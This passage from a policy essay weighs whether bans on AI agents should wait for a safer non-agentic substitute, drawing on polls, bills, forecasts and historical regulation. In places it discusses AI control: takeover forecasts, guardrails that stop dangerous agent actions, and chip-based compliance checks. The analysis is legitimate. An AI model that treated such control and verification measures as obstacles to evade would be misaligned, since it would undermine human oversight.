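Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, would avoid most of these difficulties by paying for safety and leaving the hazardous product legal. He proposes tax credits for companies that research AI safety and for customers who buy certified systems. Companies with good records would get priority for government contracts, and a presidential medal would reward the best research. His main argument is political. Few American legislators want to restrict an industry they see as competing with China, but they might vote to subsidise it. He also thinks nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good mandates, and that subsidising research now would make later mandates better.

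Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs followed. He argues that the drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed what they spent it on. AI companies may need a similar incentive, since by his account OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of its computing power and gave it 1 or 2 per cent. But the Act also gave each drug seven years without direct competition, so the tax credit wasn't solely responsible for the new drugs.

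A small credit probably wouldn't persuade customers to give up agents. Suppose an agent does a job for $100, while a non-agentic system costs $60 and needs another $80 of an employee's time. Arbel suggests a credit of perhaps 10 per cent for certified systems, which would take $6 off the price of the non-agentic system when it costs $40 more overall. The credit could easily decide which of two similar agents a company buys, so it might make agents safer without making non-agentic systems much more competitive.

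Officials would also have to decide what earns the reward. Arbel acknowledges that many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, so a company might collect a safety credit for research it would have done anyway. He proposes audits to prevent this. A mistake would waste some public money, while the same mistake under a ban could keep a useful product off the market.

Arbel's favourite example is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 without any law requiring it and let its competitors copy it. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years later, and it took decades for nearly everyone to wear the three-point kind.

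## Whether the alternative must be proven before a restriction can pass

By late 2026 no national legislature had banned AI agents. Someone who holds the substitute-first claim would say this is because nothing can yet replace them. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents are valuable, so people would miss them.
2. Legislators will not impose that loss unless people have a replacement.
3. Rival states will not join, so a country that restricts agents falls behind without becoming much safer.

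The rapid spread of coding agents supports premise 1. The other two premises are about politics, and polls, bills and talks from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on both.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

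Other polls asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64 per cent wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until proven safe or banned (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The institute campaigns for such limits, but later polls had similar results. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. In *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), Common Dreams reported 68 per cent support for a bill that would ban superintelligence.

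These answers count against premise 2, but mainly for superintelligence. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so banning it would resemble the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, which took almost nothing away from anyone. Banning coding agents would be closer to Prohibition because people already use them, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may still want to keep the agent they use at work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

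### Bills in Congress and the states

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the bill, which carries prison terms of up to 20 years. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Neither measure requires a substitute to be available first.

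The bill might even ban the substitute. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition doesn't require the system to act on its own. A version of Scientist AI that answered questions as well as human experts could therefore be illegal, and companies would have little reason to develop it. Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem because it stops only systems that are also highly autonomous.

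The bill has little chance of passing soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Two Republican senators had their own AI bills, John Kennedy's for a "kill switch" and Josh Hawley's on safety, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

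Premise 3 seems to explain the resistance better than premise 2. Cappelletti describes the fear that China would carry on while America slowed down as a central argument against sweeping restrictions. Casar said some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither objection is about customers lacking an alternative. But the bill was far from a vote, so its opponents did not yet need to rally those customers.

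State laws better fit the claim that a substitute must come first. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside audits from their bill before the governor signed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, concludes that the heaviest approaches failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

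California regulators likewise found it easier to require exhaust controls once carmakers could supply them. But safety plans are not a substitute for agents, and the companies may have lobbied hardest against the rules that would cost them most. Illinois also required outside audits, so legislators sometimes go further than most of the industry has agreed to.

### Rival states

Premise 3 requires a better substitute than premise 2 does. A non-agentic system that did 80 per cent of an agent's work might satisfy American customers, but a government worried about losing a race with China would want one that did nearly all of the agent's work. However, an agreement that both countries could verify would remove the fear of falling behind even if no substitute existed.

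Some company leaders have said they would accept such an arrangement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes both statements. It announces another bill, which would stop the building of AI data centres until Congress passed safety laws. A promise that depends on everyone else is easy to make, but the statements do suggest that both leaders worry more about the lack of an agreement than about the lack of a substitute.

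In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre argues that governments could check compliance through the few companies that make advanced AI chips. A chip could work only in an approved location, or stop after a set amount of computing until its owner obtained new permission. He still thinks China and the United States would each have to decide independently that superintelligence was not in their interest.

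Neither had clearly done so by the time Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. That week Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He and Xi nevertheless agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A dialogue doesn't restrain anyone, and analysts told ABC News that the countries faced a shared risk but were still competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). But the agreement shows that premise 3 is about current policy and could become false.

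### Banning agents without a substitute

A legislature may decide that the danger justifies losing agents altogether. In the earlier model of a firm and a legislature, society loses 500 from a ban without a substitute and avoids harm worth 300. If legislators valued the harm at more than 500, they would pass the ban whether or not they expected a substitute. The firm, now certain of the ban, would start its research, so the legislature might get a substitute without having required one.

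Some researchers consider the lack of a safe alternative a reason for a ban. The forum post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* addresses people who think the technical routes to a solution are too unpromising to justify going ahead. Some employees of the leading companies hold similar views. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill in a personal capacity, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

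This is a good reply to the view that a ban without a substitute must be unreasonable, but it is less useful for predicting what legislators will do, because legislators have to believe in the harm before they act on it. Governments negotiating over CFCs had measurements of an ozone hole, whereas Aguirre expects most people to recognise the danger of AI only after intense campaigning or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". The reply is also stronger for superintelligence than for the agents of 2026, because customers can already see the benefits of those agents.

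### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, does not mention a substitute. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it.

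Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists early signatories who agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Daron Acemoglu, who developed the theory of directed technical change, also signed. By the end of the month the Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 signatures, some from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Futurism's *Steves Unite* pointed out that OpenAI head Sam Altman and Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman were among those who had not signed.

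The Statement would keep superintelligence banned until it is proven safe. Under California's 1960 exhaust law, the state could not require a cleaner device until somebody proved that it worked, so cars stayed dirty in the meantime. AI companies had accepted a weaker version of the Statement's rule, in which each company judges its own evidence. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI made comparable promises in 2025, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

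Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes the dispute over a proposed prohibition on superintelligence. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, was one of the main objectors. He thought enforcing the prohibition would require a global body with almost unchecked power. The idea of a ban "until proven safe" troubled him most, and he said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. He couldn't see how existing research could continue under the condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

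Ball's worry is reasonable. Engineers usually show that a machine is safe by building and testing it, but the ban covers building it. The signatories therefore need evidence that researchers can gather beforehand, from weaker systems or from the design. LawZero's mathematical argument for Scientist AI is an attempt to provide such evidence. If it succeeded, the same research could provide a substitute for agents and a reason to lift the ban on superintelligence.

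Other replies to Ball were about timing. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, compared the Statement to early calls to ban child labour, whose supporters had not yet defined "child" or "labour". His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* says that the legal wording can wait until the political will exists. Ball answered that child labour is much easier to police. Without a definition, nobody can say how much proof would lift the prohibition. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions.

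### How much proof would be enough

People who argue that bans require safer substitutes beforehand face the same question, since "proven" could refer to several levels of availability. The table shows what each kind of evidence might justify.

| Evidence | Position in late 2026 | Restriction it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Safety argument on paper | Published for the Predictor, with untested assumptions | None by itself, though it is a reason to fund research |
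| Working guardrail | In development at LawZero | A rule that every agent must have one |
| Parity with agents on some tasks | Ordinary language models can already give advice | A ban on agents for those tasks |
| Parity with agents on all tasks | No non-agentic system comes close | A general ban on agents |

A safety argument on paper is even weaker evidence than the EPA had for the diesel soot filter. The EPA could at least explain why it expected each remaining step to be finished in time, but LawZero still lacks an algorithm for one central step, so a regulator could not credibly say when the alternative would be ready.

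A guardrail is a more persuasive product, but it could weaken the case for a ban. If it reliably stopped dangerous actions, legislators could require one on every agent and let people keep the agents. That would be a performance standard, more like the case of the catalytic converter than the CFC phase-out.

Requiring parity on all tasks is too strict. A system that never acts cannot install a software fix overnight, however good its advice, so anyone who insists on full parity in effect opposes any general restriction. Even if the law required parity only in answering questions, the standard would keep rising as agents improved. If the best non-agentic system always stayed a year behind the best agent, it would match the agents of 2026 in 2027 but would never match the agents currently on sale. A law would need a fixed test, like California's exhaust limits, which were set in parts per million.

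The most useful standard is that the alternative performs as well on some tasks, because a legislature can then act one task at a time. It can start with work where the customer mainly wants an answer.

### Five years or one

The historical substitutes arrived years after governments acted. Most new American cars had catalytic converters a little under four years after the 1970 law, but the full carbon monoxide limit took about a decade. DuPont sold its first HFC refrigerants four years after the Montreal Protocol, using a compound it had identified in 1976. CFC-free inhalers took about twenty years. Each project began with at least a known compound or a rough prototype.

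Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

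The forecasters' main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with AI accounting for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the forecasters warn that they wrote quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within a year and wants a pause. He adds that many people remain sceptical.

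Suppose serious work on a substitute starts in January 2027 and takes five years, finishing in early 2032. If AI made the research 1.7 times as fast, the work would take about three years and finish around the end of 2029. LawZero probably can't count on that speedup, because it has far less computing power than Anthropic and Bengio himself warns against using untrusted AI to design its successors.

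On either schedule, a legislature that waits for the substitute would act two to four years after the AI Futures Project expects the first AI that can replace human researchers. By then the harm might already have happened. Customers would also be used to much better agents, so the substitute would have more to match.

A legislature that restricts agents first could avoid this, since the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. But the restriction would have to survive the three to five years people would wait for a good replacement. In the United States, a five-year wait from January 2027 would include two congressional elections and a presidential one. By comparison, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days.

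If the sceptics are right and such AI is decades away, there is time to develop the substitute first, and an early ban would deprive people of useful products for little gain. A premature call for restriction can also damage later ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Mowshowitz says that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about more advanced AI. But if the forecasts are even roughly right, waiting is the riskier mistake, because a government can repeal a ban that came too early.

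### Mixed sequences

Governments can also combine the two orders, for example by first restricting agents where a non-agentic system already does the job. A law could forbid AI from changing a patient's treatment by itself but allow it to advise the doctor, which language models without access to other software can already do. Aguirre's strict liability would have a similar effect, because he would exempt largely passive systems, whose developers would usually pay only if they were at fault. The main weakness of starting with the easy cases is that they may not be the dangerous ones. Hospitals would give up agents they hardly needed, while AI companies could go on using agents to design more powerful AI, the practice Bengio most wants to stop.

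Governments could also start with a modest binding rule and tighten it, as they did with the limits on CFCs. A state might begin by making developers publish safety plans, then require outside audits, and later require approval before release. Aguirre's caps on computing power are also adjustable. He would start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for everything that goes into a model's output, including its training. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, the cap would have to fall to an eighth of its starting level within three years to keep abilities where they were. The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Governments took three years to get from halving CFCs to banning them, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace human researchers sooner than that. The early steps also give companies little reason to build non-agentic systems,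 because an agent's developer can publish a safety plan too.

Legislators who doubt that a substitute will appear could delay a ban until a regulator has certified one. For example, a law could require banks to stop letting agents change live software one year after a regulator certifies a non-agentic system that finds 95 per cent of the flaws in a fixed set of programs. This would reassure the banks, but the companies that sell agents would gain from every year without a certificate, as California's carmakers did in the early 1960s. The agent companies also make the best systems for finding flaws, and they could decline to submit one for certification. An outsider such as LawZero would then have to meet the standard alone, perhaps years after agents had become much more capable.

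Governments can fund research on an alternative before passing any restriction, as Canada and Germany have done. A government could also promise to buy the first certified system. An order for 50,000 licences at $1,000 a year would be worth $50 million annually, more than LawZero had raised by April 2026. Subsidies are easier to pass than bans, and the research would be useful even if no restriction followed. Their main weakness is that they leave agents on sale, so companies can keep using them instead of switching to the subsidised system. The funding may not even produce a non-agentic system, because Bengio plans to build an agent once the guardrail is finished. A government that wanted a non-agentic substitute would have to specify that in the contract.
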